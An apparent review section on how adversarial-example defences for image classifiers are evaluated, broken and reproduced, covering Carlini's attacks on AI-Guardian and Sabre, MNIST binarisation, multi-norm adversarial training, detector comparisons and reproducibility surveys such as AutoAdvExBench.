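Carlini had chosen AI-Guardian partly because its evaluation looked wrong. The paper reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at an ℓ∞ budget of 2.0, although a budget of 1.0, the full range of a pixel, already lets an attacker replace any image with any other. It also reported a success rate below 15% for an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of an image, which contains nearly all the ink of most MNIST digits. On one MNIST curve, the success rate fell from 20% at a budget of 0.75 to under 10% at 1.0, although a larger budget can only help the attacker.

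The Sabre paper had similar problems. Carlini (2024) pointed out in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that it reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey. In another experiment, accuracy was 83% without an attack and 94% under attack. Sabre's developers replied that their defence removes noise from the images and so improves accuracy. But an attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack that causes fewer errors than no attack is too weak to measure robustness.

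The objection about copies doesn't apply here, because all these figures come from the original papers. But they don't show how robust either defence is at a normal budget, since an evaluation can be badly wrong at a budget of 2.0 while the claim at 0.25 happens to be true. Impossible figures are a good reason to attack a defence again, but finding out whether it is broken requires running that attack.

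### Sabre's first release

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposes filtering an image's frequencies to remove adversarial noise and then reconstructing the image for the classifier. Carlini downloaded the paper's code and changed one line.

The original attack code treated Sabre's filter as if it left the image unchanged and computed a substitute gradient, as an attacker would against a rounding defence. But the filter had a useful gradient of its own, and the substitute was misleading.

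A two-pixel example shows how that can happen. Suppose a filter subtracts the average of the two pixels from each, and the attacker wants to raise a score equal to three times the first filtered value plus the second. Both pixels start at 0.5, so the filtered values and the score are 0. If the attacker ignores the filter when computing the gradient, the result is (3, 1). Both entries are positive, so FGSM with a budget of 0.3 raises both pixels to 0.8. The filter subtracts the new average, and the score is still 0. If the attacker includes the filter, the gradient is (1, −1), so FGSM moves the pixels to 0.8 and 0.2. The filtered values become 0.3 and −0.3, and the score rises to 0.6.

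Carlini's edit removed the substitute gradient. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, accuracy under attack fell below 5%, and with 100 attack steps it fell to 0%. The defence and the rest of the attack were still the developers' code, so any error in this experiment had to come from the one changed line or from code the developers had released.

### A defence component that the paper left out

Diallo and Patras replied, according to Carlini, that their initial release had been incomplete. They published a second version with a component, not described in the paper, that rounds the pixel values. The code rounds to one decimal place if a setting that is evidently the attacker's budget is below 0.08, and to whole numbers otherwise. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, every pixel therefore becomes either black (0) or white (1). At 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the code rounds to tenths.

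Rounding needs a substitute gradient, and this time the evaluation did not use one. Carlini added one around the rounding step, again by changing a single line, and the attack then succeeded on 21% of MNIST images. Against binarisation alone, without the rest of Sabre, it succeeded on 13%.

The second version was still fairly robust on MNIST, but the comparison suggests that this robustness came from binarisation, which works well there because most pixels are already nearly black or white. Sabre's own filter seems to have weakened the combination. Without the test of binarisation alone, a reader could easily have taken the remaining robustness as support for Sabre.

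The developers told Carlini that they had left the rounding out of the paper because it was not fundamental to their method and space was limited. Carlini replied that this contradicts their defence of the code. If the rounding is inessential, the first release was a fair test and Sabre failed it, but if Sabre needs the rounding, the paper should have described it.

His argument is convincing about the published method, but it doesn't establish what produced the numbers in the paper. Diallo and Patras may have run their experiments with the rounding on, in which case the first release was a bad copy of the system they had measured. Either way, the defence described in the paper fails, because a reader who followed the paper would have built a system without the rounding, and the first break would apply to it.

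### The third and fourth versions

After seeing the second attack, the developers said their fix needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10. Carlini asked for details six times in six weeks and then appealed to the conference's programme chairs, without success. He published his findings on 6 May 2024. Later that month he received a third version, which changed about 300 lines of code and again went beyond what the paper described. He reduced accuracy to 0% once more by commenting out one line during the attack.

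For the CIFAR-10 test, Carlini had to train a model himself using the developers' code. The objection about copies is relevant again because the weights were his own. A defender could fairly ask whether he had used suitable training settings, though the answer would not affect the MNIST results.

The final version of Carlini's note, dated 1 July 2024, also covers a fourth version of the code:

| Code | Change from the version before | Outcome |
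|---|---|---|
| First release | None | Below 5% accuracy on MNIST at 0.3, and 0% with 100 attack steps |
| Second version | Rounds pixel values | 21% attack success on MNIST, compared with 13% for binarisation alone |
| Third version | About 300 lines | 0% accuracy after one line is removed during the attack |
| Fourth version | A further revision | Does not reproduce the paper's own figure of 93% |

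The fourth version does not reproduce the published 93%, even before anyone tries a new attack. Breaking it is therefore weak evidence about the system behind that result, but the code cannot support the published figure either. The developers would need to identify the exact version, settings and weights that produced the figure before anyone could test it.

Carlini's note reproduces a reply from Diallo and Patras, but most of what is known about their position comes from Carlini, their opponent in the dispute. They do not appear to have published an erratum or a separate account, so the explanations for the missing component call for some caution. The edits to the first two versions are easier to check because Carlini printed them in full.

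### MagNet and two relatives

An earlier case shows how an attacker can use copies in the attack itself. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested three defences and stated how they obtained each one.

MagNet uses autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. One set rejects images it reproduces poorly. Another replaces each accepted image with its reconstruction, which should remove small adversarial changes. APE-GAN works similarly but trains its cleaning network against a second network trained to distinguish cleaned images from real ones. The third defence, "Efficient Defenses", adds random noise to the training images and caps each neuron's output at 1.

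For MagNet on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner used the developers' code but trained their own models. The code did not include the CIFAR-10 defence, so they rebuilt that part from the paper. They used the developers' code for APE-GAN and wrote their own for the noise defence because they could not obtain the original. The table gives their MNIST results for the first 1,000 test images with random target digits:

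| Defence | Origin of the code | Attack success | Mean ℓ2 change, undefended | Mean ℓ2 change, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | Developers | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| APE-GAN | Developers | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| Noise and capped neurons | Re-implementation | 100% | 2.04 | 2.58 |

The size of the change matters because the attack had no fixed budget. Fooling the defended networks required changes 6% to 37% larger than fooling the undefended ones. Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that all three defences increase robustness by about 30% is a loose summary. On CIFAR-10, their figures give an increase of 67% for APE-GAN and 20% for the noise defence.

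The MagNet paper claimed robustness only against an attacker who knows the classifier and the type of defence but not the weights of the autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence within this limit. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, made adversarial examples that fooled all of them as far as possible, and tested these on a defence with 16 different autoencoders, whose weights they had not used.

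An attack that transfers to 16 autoencoders not used to build it will probably transfer to the developers' own as well, so a defender can't easily blame a particular set of weights. This is still an inference, because Carlini and Wagner trained both those 16 and the autoencoders used to build the attack. If their training differed from the original in an important way, both groups could have shared a weakness that the developers' autoencoders lack.

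For APE-GAN, they also looked for the cause. The cleaning network should bring an attacked image closer to the original. However, the average distance from the originals was 4.3 for the attacked images and 5.8 for the cleaned ones, so the network was making the damage worse. This suggests that the problem is in the central component of the defence rather than a detail of the code.

The noise defence is the least certain of the three cases, since Carlini and Wagner tested only their own re-implementation and did not compare its performance with the published results. But the defence is very simple, and the paper specifies its main setting on MNIST, a noise standard deviation of 0.3. Carlini and Wagner also tested its two parts separately. Noise alone raised the mean change to 2.66, slightly more than the full defence did, and capping the neurons alone raised it to 2.14. So a mistake in one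 part would not explain why the other gave so little protection.

### When a break counts against the original

A copy is tied most closely to the original when it has the same weights, as AI-Guardian's official models do. If an attack stays within the threat model and defeats the developers' own network, the robustness claim for that network is false, even if the attacker can't explain why the attack works. Code released by the developers is nearly as good, provided that they accept it as the complete defence, which the Sabre case shows they may not.

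A break on different weights can also count against the published defence if it has a known cause in a component that the paper describes. Defensive distillation is an example, because any faithful copy will have the enlarged logits that hide the gradient. A re-implementer can establish the cause by removing or repairing the component and repeating the attack. Carlini did something similar for Sabre when he compared the full system with binarisation alone. A plausible explanation is not enough, because a bug elsewhere in the copy could produce the same accuracy.

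When the original weights are unavailable, retraining the defence many times can show that a break doesn't depend on one random start or one choice of secret. But every model may share the same mistake. A hundred copies would all be easy to break if they were trained with the wrong pixel scale or lacked an important component. It helps to vary the settings that the paper leaves open and, if possible, to have a second person write the code. Running the original attack on the copies first can also expose a shared mistake.

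If the developers respond by adding a new component, the earlier break still applies to the method as published. The revised defence needs its own evaluation. It would be unfair to assume that it must fail because the previous version did, or to describe it as the defence the conference accepted.

AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that asks AI systems to break published defences, does not treat breaks of its implementations as definitive verdicts on the original papers. This is sensible for a large collection, where nobody can investigate every failure in as much detail as Carlini gave AI-Guardian. A re-implementer with only a copy can still report a useful result, such as "a version built from the paper's description, with these settings, has 0% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3". The defence's developers can then respond by releasing their weights or naming the setting that the copy got wrong.

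## Does a result on MNIST hold for other perturbations and other images?

An MNIST network can withstand many ℓ∞ attacks without special training if every pixel is rounded to 0 or 1 (binarisation) before the network classifies the image. This works because MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and an ℓ∞ attacker cannot change any single pixel very much. High accuracy under attack on MNIST may therefore not carry over to photographs, or even to other kinds of change to the same digits.

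### What rounding does to an attack

With a rounding threshold of 0.5 and the usual ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, which rounds back to 0, or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7, which rounds back to 1. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold. For example, five pixels across the edge of a pen stroke might have the values 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1. Without rounding, the attacker can change all five. With rounding, the network receives 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the attacker can change only the middle value, although it then changes from 0 to 1 rather than by at most 0.3.

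Binarisation is an incomplete defence because an attacker can still cause an error by flipping the right grey pixels. With a perturbation budget slightly above 0.5, the attacker can flip every pixel.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that binarising the input of an ordinary network made it about as robust as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and suggests that this is because MNIST images are nearly binary. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, found a larger difference when they combined many attacks, but its size depended on the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network had 88% accuracy and the binarised one 64%, while at about 0.34 both had about 50%.

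Rounding pixels to 0 or 1 works less well on colour photographs, because their values span the whole range. It would block most changes at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031, but it would also remove much of the detail that the classifier needs. Finer rounding keeps the detail but creates more thresholds that an attacker can push values across. Sabre's second version, for example, rounded CIFAR-10 values to tenths. If the values are evenly spread, about 63% of them lie within 0.031 of a rounding threshold, and crossing one changes the rounded value by 0.1, more than three times the budget.

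### Thresholds inside the trained network

Adversarial training on MNIST produces a similar mechanism without anyone programming it. Mądry and colleagues had found that only three filters in the first layer of their robust networks did anything, and that each ignored pixels below some value. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the approximate formulas for one of these networks, where $x$ is the pixel value:

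$$\max(0,\,0.6(x-0.3)),\quad \max(0,\,1.34(x-0.3)),\quad \max(0,\,0.86(x-0.7))$$

All three filters output 0 for a black pixel, even after an attacker raises it to 0.3. For a white pixel, they output 0.42, 0.94 and 0.26. If the attacker lowers the white pixel to 0.7, they output 0.24, 0.54 and 0, so the first two filters still separate it clearly from a black one. With a budget of 0.35, black pixels would begin to activate those two filters, which probably explains why accuracy falls steeply just above 0.3.

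The later layers had changed too. Mądry and colleagues found that the constants the last layer adds to the ten logits were far from equal and followed a similar pattern in two networks trained from different initial weights. They suggest that some digits are especially vulnerable to attack and that training made the networks less likely to predict those digits.

### Few pixels, large changes

These filters protect the network only while no pixel moves by much more than 0.3. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5 can raise six black pixels to 0.6, since 0.6 × √6 = 1.47, and each pixel then activates the first two filters. An ℓ0 attacker can set a limited number of pixels to any value.

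To measure how much this matters, Schott and colleagues compared an undefended convolutional network, a network trained and tested on binarised images, a nearest-neighbour classifier, the network Mądry and colleagues released for their challenge, and two versions of a new design called analysis by synthesis (ABS). Their attacks included gradient methods, the same methods with numerically estimated gradients, images transferred from another network, random noise, and searches that use only the predicted label. For each image, they kept the smallest successful change that any attack found.

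One of the label-only searches, the Pointwise Attack, was new. It adds black and white specks until the classifier misclassifies the image, then restores each changed pixel to its original value if the image stays misclassified. It stops when it cannot restore any more pixels.

The table gives the accuracy at each budget, with the median size of the smallest change in brackets:

| Classifier | Clean | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ2, 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
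|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1% | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| Binarised input | 98.5% | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 22% (0.19) | 53% (1.5) | 34% (10) |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| ABS, binarised input | 99.0% | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

Changing four pixels was typically enough to fool the adversarially trained network, compared with nine for the undefended one. Even random specks fooled it, at a median of 13.5 pixels, compared with 44 for the undefended network. A likely reason is that no black background pixel rose above 0.3 during training, so the network could safely treat any bright pixel as ink.

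Under the ℓ2 norm, the adversarially trained network did better than the undefended one but worse than nearest neighbours. Mądry and colleagues, using PGD, had reported that it kept good accuracy for ℓ2 changes as large as 4.5. When Schott and colleagues tested it with a budget of 1.5, an iterated gradient attack also left accuracy at 88%, but the label-only Boundary Attack lowered it to 37%. Tramèr and Boneh attribute the difference to the network's threshold filters, whose gradient is zero for the black pixels that make up most of the image.

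Binarisation makes ℓ2 attacks slightly easier. The attacker only has to raise a black pixel to 0.5 to turn it white in the rounded image. Flipping nine pixels therefore requires an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 × √9 = 1.5, whereas changing them fully from black to white would require 3.

Schott and colleagues conclude that the adversarially trained network "overfits" to the ℓ∞ norm. Tramèr and Boneh find this criticism somewhat unfair, because the network does what it was trained to do. The ℓ∞ claim holds up in these experiments, but the ℓ2 claim does not. Repeating the original PGD test on a good copy of the network would have wrongly confirmed the ℓ2 claim.

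### Classifying a digit by redrawing it

ABS works differently from an ordinary classifier. It has ten generators, one per digit, each of which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image of that digit. To classify an image $x$, the program searches for the $z$ with which each generator reproduces $x$ best, and picks the digit with the highest score:

$$s_c(x)=\max_z\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2-K(z)\Big)$$

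Here $G_c(z)$ is the image from the generator for digit $c$, σ is a constant, and $K(z)$ is a penalty for unusual values of $z$. The search tries 8,000 random values for each digit and then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.

This design is appealing because small ℓ2 changes can only have a small effect on the scores. Suppose the closest 4 the program can draw is at distance 3 from the image, and the closest 9 is at distance 6. If we ignore the penalty, an attacker who changes the image by ε can at worst increase the first distance to 3 + ε and reduce the second to 6 − ε, so the label stays "4" as long as ε is below 1.5. Schott and colleagues derive a bound of this kind for each image, assuming the search has found the closest drawing.

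They also designed an attack for ABS, which repeatedly mixes 1% of the best drawing of a wrong digit into the image until the label changes. Many of the resulting adversarial examples look halfway between two digits, so a person might also be unsure of the digit.

Schott and colleagues claim state-of-the-art robustness for all three norms, but the claim relies on results from both versions of ABS. The plain version has 80% accuracy under the ℓ2 attacks and 8% under the ℓ∞ attacks. Binarising the input raises the ℓ∞ figure to 77% and lowers the ℓ2 figure to 39%. A ranking can also depend on the budget chosen. The binarised version has lower accuracy than the adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.3, but they point out that a budget of 0.35 would have reversed the order.

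It is still uncertain how robust ABS is. ABS classifies an image using a search, so an attacker cannot obtain gradients in the usual way. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this might give it an unfair advantage. A later comparison, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), also relied on numerically estimated gradients for ABS, so it gives only another upper bound on robust accuracy. The method would also be difficult to apply to photographs, since Schott and colleagues write that using one generator per class does not scale efficiently to more classes or more complex images.

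### Training against three norms at once

If adversarial training protects only against the attack it uses, one remedy is to train on several attacks. Tramèr and Boneh tried this on MNIST with budgets of 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, 2 in the ℓ2 norm and 10 in the ℓ1 norm, which sums the sizes of the changes to all pixels. They kept the architecture of Mądry and colleagues and trained for 10 epochs. The "max" version trained the network on whichever of the three attacked images had the highest loss, while the "average" version trained it on all three.

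They then attacked 1,000 test images in several ways for each norm. The last column counts an image as correct only if it survived every attack:

| Training attack | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
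| Average of the three | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| Max of the three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Separate networks each reached at least 71.8% for their own norm, so a single network that matched all of them could in principle reach 71.8% in the last column, but the best single network scored 19 points lower.

Gradient masking accounts for part of the shortfall. These are the results for two ℓ2 attacks on four of the networks:

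| Training attack | PGD | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 31.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% |
| ℓ2 | 74.7% | 81.7% |
| Max of the three | 75.7% | 59.7% |

PGD is the stronger attack on the undefended network and on the one trained with ℓ2 attacks. On the other two networks, the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, is stronger, which is a sign of gradient masking. Training against three norms again produced threshold filters, because they work well against ℓ∞ attacks. The same filters stopped PGD from finding good ℓ1 and ℓ2 examples, so the training loss was low even though such examples existed. Tramèr and Boneh take this as evidence that even training with a strong iterated attack can result in gradient masking, contrary to what researchers had believed.

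Surprisingly, the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks withstands ℓ2 PGD better than the network trained on ℓ2 PGD itself (78.1% against 74.7%). Training the ℓ2 network happened to produce a solution that also holds up against other ℓ2 attacks, although masking the gradients would have been the easier way to lower the training loss.

A re-implementer cannot count on a defence holding up against several kinds of perturbation. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* found that "max" and "average" training on MNIST often led to masked gradients and did not reliably balance robustness to the different attacks. Its evaluation therefore combined PGD in three norms with the Pointwise Attack.

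Some of the conflict between norms may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is unavoidable in a simplified task, though real digits may behave differently. In this task, every example has the label +1 or −1, one strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with it. An ℓ1 attacker can use the whole perturbation budget to reverse the strong feature, while an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the correlation of all the weak ones. A +1 example after the ℓ1 attack then follows the same distribution as a −1 example after the ℓ∞ attack. No classifier can tell the two apart, so none can do better than guessing (50% accuracy) on average over the two attacks.

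The same researchers also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to 3 pixels. After ordinary ℓ∞ training, the model correctly classified only 0.2% of images under both the ℓ∞ attack and the rotation-and-shift attack. "Max" training on both attacks raised this to 83.8%. But accuracy fell to 62.6% when an attacker could mix the two, for instance by applying half the allowed rotation and half the allowed ℓ∞ change to the same image. Robustness to each of two attacks therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a mixture of them, even when each part of the mixture is weaker.

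### Ten detectors on two sets of images

The clearest comparison of MNIST with photographs comes from Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, who tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They had to rebuild seven of them because no code was available. In the first round, the attacker used their ℓ2 attack on the classifier and ignored the detector. Four of the methods gave these results:

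| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra class for adversarial examples | Detects 98.5% | Detects 70%, but wrongly flags 40% of clean images |
| Principal components of the image | Clear difference from clean images | No detectable difference |
| Kernel density | Works | 80% of adversarial examples look more normal than the originals |
| Dropout | Detects 75% | Detects 95% |

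Principal component analysis rewrites each image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the training set. On MNIST, adversarial examples had unusually large weights on the last patterns, which suggested a basic difference between them and clean images. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly 0 in MNIST. The attack had made some of them slightly brighter. The last 74 patterns consist mostly of border pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving those pixels unchanged. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such empty border.

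Kernel density compares an image's values in the network's last hidden layer with those of training images that have the same label, and flags the image if it is far from all of them. Carlini and Wagner think it works on MNIST because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, and earlier work had found a closely related method effective there. Later results from Schott and colleagues are consistent with this, since plain nearest neighbours beat adversarial training under the ℓ2 norm.

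Dropout shows the opposite pattern, working better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The detector leaves dropout switched on, classifies the image 30 times and flags it if the answers vary too much. It caught more attacks on CIFAR-10 and was also harder to evade there when the attacker took it into account. This adaptive attack needed a mean ℓ2 change of 3.68 on MNIST, up 80% from 2.05, and 1.1 on CIFAR-10, up about fivefold. A change of 1.1 is still too small for a person to notice, but Carlini and Wagner consider dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they did not break completely.

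Someone who had tested only on MNIST would probably have preferred kernel density, because evading it required a mean change of 3.81. (The paper calls dropout's 3.68 the largest, which its own figures contradict.) On CIFAR-10, kernel density was useless and dropout was the best of the ten. Neither the ranking nor the size of the effect on MNIST held on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner advise researchers never to evaluate a defence on MNIST alone.

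### Can a defence fail on MNIST and work elsewhere?

When a defence claimed robustness on MNIST and on a larger dataset, Athalye and colleagues attacked it only on the larger one. This is a sensible use of limited time, because a break on CIFAR-10 defeats the more ambitious claim, while a defence might survive an attack on MNIST only because the pixels are black and white. But it leaves the MNIST claim untested, and the detectors show that results on the two datasets can differ.

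A defence that fails on MNIST does not necessarily fail on photographs. Photographs are often harder to defend. Adversarial training, for example, reaches much lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, even with a far smaller perturbation budget. But the dropout detector did better on the harder images, and training against several norms lost less accuracy on them. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks together, and it reached 61.1% accuracy under both. Separate networks had reached 71.0% and 66.2%, so joint training fell about 5 points short of the lower figure. On MNIST, the "max" network had at most 62.6% accuracy under the same two norms, at least about 16 points below the 78.5% that separate networks would allow.

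The comparison is imperfect because the MNIST network also had to withstand ℓ2 attacks, and the budgets differ. The mechanism still supports the comparison. On CIFAR-10, the Pointwise Attack was weaker than the gradient attacks against every network, so there was no sign of the masking that spoiled training on MNIST. MNIST's nearly binary pixels make it unusually easy to defend against perturbations in one norm, but harder to defend against the others. A defence can therefore fail or succeed on MNIST for reasons that don't apply to photographs.

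Tramèr and Boneh conclude that researchers should keep MNIST as a benchmark, because nobody had yet trained a network on it that was highly robust in all three norms. They doubt that current methods will scale to harder images if they fail on such simple ones. Schott and colleagues also regard MNIST as unsolved. They would call it solved when a network has at least 99% clean accuracy and its adversarial examples look ambiguous to people as well.

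There are other good reasons to use MNIST. A successful attack within the stated threat model refutes a robustness claim about MNIST, regardless of results on photographs. Exact verification is feasible for some MNIST networks, and training them repeatedly takes little compute. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* still used MNIST in 2026 to compare networks trained from different random seeds.

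Small images and networks also make it easier to find out why a defence works. One of the ten methods keeps only the first few principal components of each digit. A fully connected network was nearly three times as robust with 25 components as with all 784. But when Carlini and Wagner trained a convolutional network on images rebuilt from the reduced set of components, it was no more robust than an ordinary convolutional network. They needed only 26 quickly trained models to show that the apparent gain depended on a weak baseline.

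The most useful MNIST baseline for a re-implementer is an undefended network with binarised input. It takes one extra line of code and had 64% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 in tests by Schott and colleagues. If a re-implemented defence does no better under equally strong attacks, the result does not show that its added complexity improves robustness.

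## How many published defences can be reproduced, and can AI systems do the work?

Researchers who rebuild a defence often pick one they already doubt, so their results don't show what share of all published defences can be reproduced. Several surveys have tried to estimate reproducibility rates, some for defences and some for machine learning in general. Their percentages vary from 7% to 64%, mostly because they counted different things.

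### From 1,652 papers to 46

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (*AutoAdvExBench*, 2025) needed many working defences on which to test AI systems. They started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years. A simple statistical classifier reduced these to about 10,000, and GPT-4o, a language model, picked out 1,652 that might propose a defence against adversarial examples. The researchers then dropped papers without a link to public code and sorted the rest by hand, which left 211.

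Dividing 211 by 1,652 gives 13%, but this isn't the share of defence papers with public code. GPT-4o had instructions to include doubtful cases, so many of the 1,652 probably don't propose a defence. The researchers also left out most of the dozens of adversarial training variants, because an attack on one would probably work on the others.

Carlini and colleagues then tried to run the code and succeeded for 46 of the 211 papers, or 22%. Most of the others still failed after a few hours of work. Typical obstacles were outdated libraries, such as version 0.11 of TensorFlow, and missing instructions for installing the software or training a model. They state that they are not claiming the papers that failed contain errors, since in many cases they couldn't set up a suitable software environment. Developers of many of the defences helped, so not all 46 successes were unaided.

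Code that runs may still not match the original defence. For example, the benchmark's version of the Trapdoor defence labels only 37.7% of images correctly before any attack. Trapdoor is meant to detect attacks, so the figure may partly reflect how the benchmark counts rejected images, but the re-implementation may also be poor. Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have used unsuitable settings or simplified some of the defences.

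*Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* (2024) describes similar obstacles, including version conflicts and incompatible hardware, in an attempt to check published results on provable robustness. In other fields, data can also become unavailable. FICS Research's *The Reproducibility Revolution* (2025) mentions an award-winning study of website cookies for which 14.9% of the original web addresses no longer worked when researchers tried to repeat it. Anyone can still download the same MNIST images, but the programs written for them stop working.

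### Matching a number to within 3%

*Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter test to a smaller and more varied sample. Its 35 papers cover privacy, fairness and the marking of stolen models as well as adversarial examples, because the researchers wanted to combine several protections in one system. Eleven papers had no public code or other artefacts, and the researchers dropped four more that used tabular data instead of images. They ran the official code for each of the remaining 20 and counted a result as reproduced if it came within 3% of the published one.

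Fourteen papers passed, which is 70% of those the researchers tested and 40% of the original 35. The other six had bugs that the researchers could not fix. Some of the 14 needed small repairs, such as newer versions of Python or the libraries. The detailed list in the paper has 37 entries, so all these counts are approximate.

Six of the papers concern adversarial examples. Sharma and colleagues reproduced the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a faster variant of it, but could not combine either with their other tools. TRADES depended on an old version of the software that runs programs on graphics processors, so they could replicate it only with modifications. MagNet needed very little work. Sharma and colleagues list the other two, including defensive distillation, as having no public artefact.

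They also packaged the working tools in containers, which hold a program together with the exact library versions it needs so that it runs the same way on another computer. They could do this for nearly everything that ran, although one method for marking models depended on such old software that they describe it as challenging. Many of the failures in *AutoAdvExBench* would not have happened if the original developers had published containers.

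Moving a method to new data caused different problems. Sharma and colleagues used CIFAR-10 throughout, even when the original paper had not. One method for finding unusual training images gave the published results on the original datasets but did not work on CIFAR-10. A privacy method failed with the standard network ResNet-18 but worked with the smaller ResNet-20 after a change to batch normalisation. Such a failure doesn't contradict the original paper unless the paper claimed that its method would work on other data.

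The 3% tolerance is easy to apply, but it does not suit every claim. The copy that Debenedetti and colleagues trained fell 3.66 points short of the published accuracy and would probably have failed, although it was still far more robust than an undefended network. A copy would also pass if it matched a published figure that was itself inflated.

### Results that cannot be compared

*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026) reviews a neighbouring field, the use of generative adversarial networks (GANs) to defend computer systems. The review did not involve running any code. A GAN consists of two networks, one that generates artificial data and another that is trained to tell those data from real data. Security researchers use GANs, for instance, to produce extra examples of rare attacks or to recognise unusual network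 traffic. Despite the word "adversarial", only 16 of the 231 experimental studies in the review are about making a model withstand attacks.

Of those 231 studies, which date from 2021 to mid-2026, 17 shared a public artefact and 16 shared code. Sixteen reported repeated runs, and only two gave their random seeds. A re-implementer would therefore usually have to work from the text, and could rarely tell whether a difference from the published result was larger than the normal variation between runs.

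The review also found 150 pairs of results that used the same dataset and measure. A fair comparison of two methods also requires the same training-test split and the same preprocessing. None of the 150 pairs met both conditions, and six compared a result with itself. Missing information probably explains part of this, because 71 of the 231 studies did not describe how they split or validated their data.

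MNIST's official training and test sets remove much of this difficulty. The review's sample is also incomplete, because the full text of 410 of the 718 articles selected for assessment could not be obtained. Nobody knows whether those articles share code more or less often than the others.

### Code, numbers and text

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly 750 machine-learning papers published at leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022 to see whether other people could reproduce the results using the published code and data. According to Sharma and colleagues, this was possible for about 20% of the papers.

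In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2019) reports trying to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers from their written descriptions, using his own code instead of the authors'. He succeeded with 162, or 64%.

| Survey | Sample | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues | 231 experiments with GANs in cybersecurity | Sharing any public artefact | 7% |
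| Olszewski and colleagues | Nearly 750 machine-learning papers in security | Obtaining the results with the authors' artefacts | About 20% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 211 varied defences with public code | Getting the code to run | 22% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 35 papers on protecting machine learning | Coming within 3% of the published result | 40% |
| Raff | 255 machine-learning papers | Rebuilding the method from the text | 64% |

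Sharma and colleagues chose different papers from Raff, whose selection covers machine learning in general, so the table doesn't show that rebuilding a method from text is three times as easy as running existing code. One experienced person's success rate also depends on that person's skill. Nor does the table show that matching a number is easier than running a program, which is impossible because the program has to run first.

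A study's reproduction rate depends as much on which papers it starts with as on how it tests them. If Sharma and colleagues had started with papers that had official, usable code, as Carlini and colleagues roughly did, they would have reported 70% instead of 40%. If Carlini and colleagues had counted defence papers without code as failures, their 22% would have been lower.

The time allowed also affects how many papers can be reproduced. *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* proposes treating reproduction like survival in a medical study, where researchers record how long something takes as well as whether it happens. On this view, a failed attempt shows only that success would have taken longer than the time spent. Some of the 165 papers that Carlini and colleagues could not get working within a few hours might have run after another afternoon of work, though others might never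 run again.

*What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (2024) finds that papers use the terms repeatability, reproducibility and replicability interchangeably, and identifies at least eight different aspects of scientific rigour that they study under these names.

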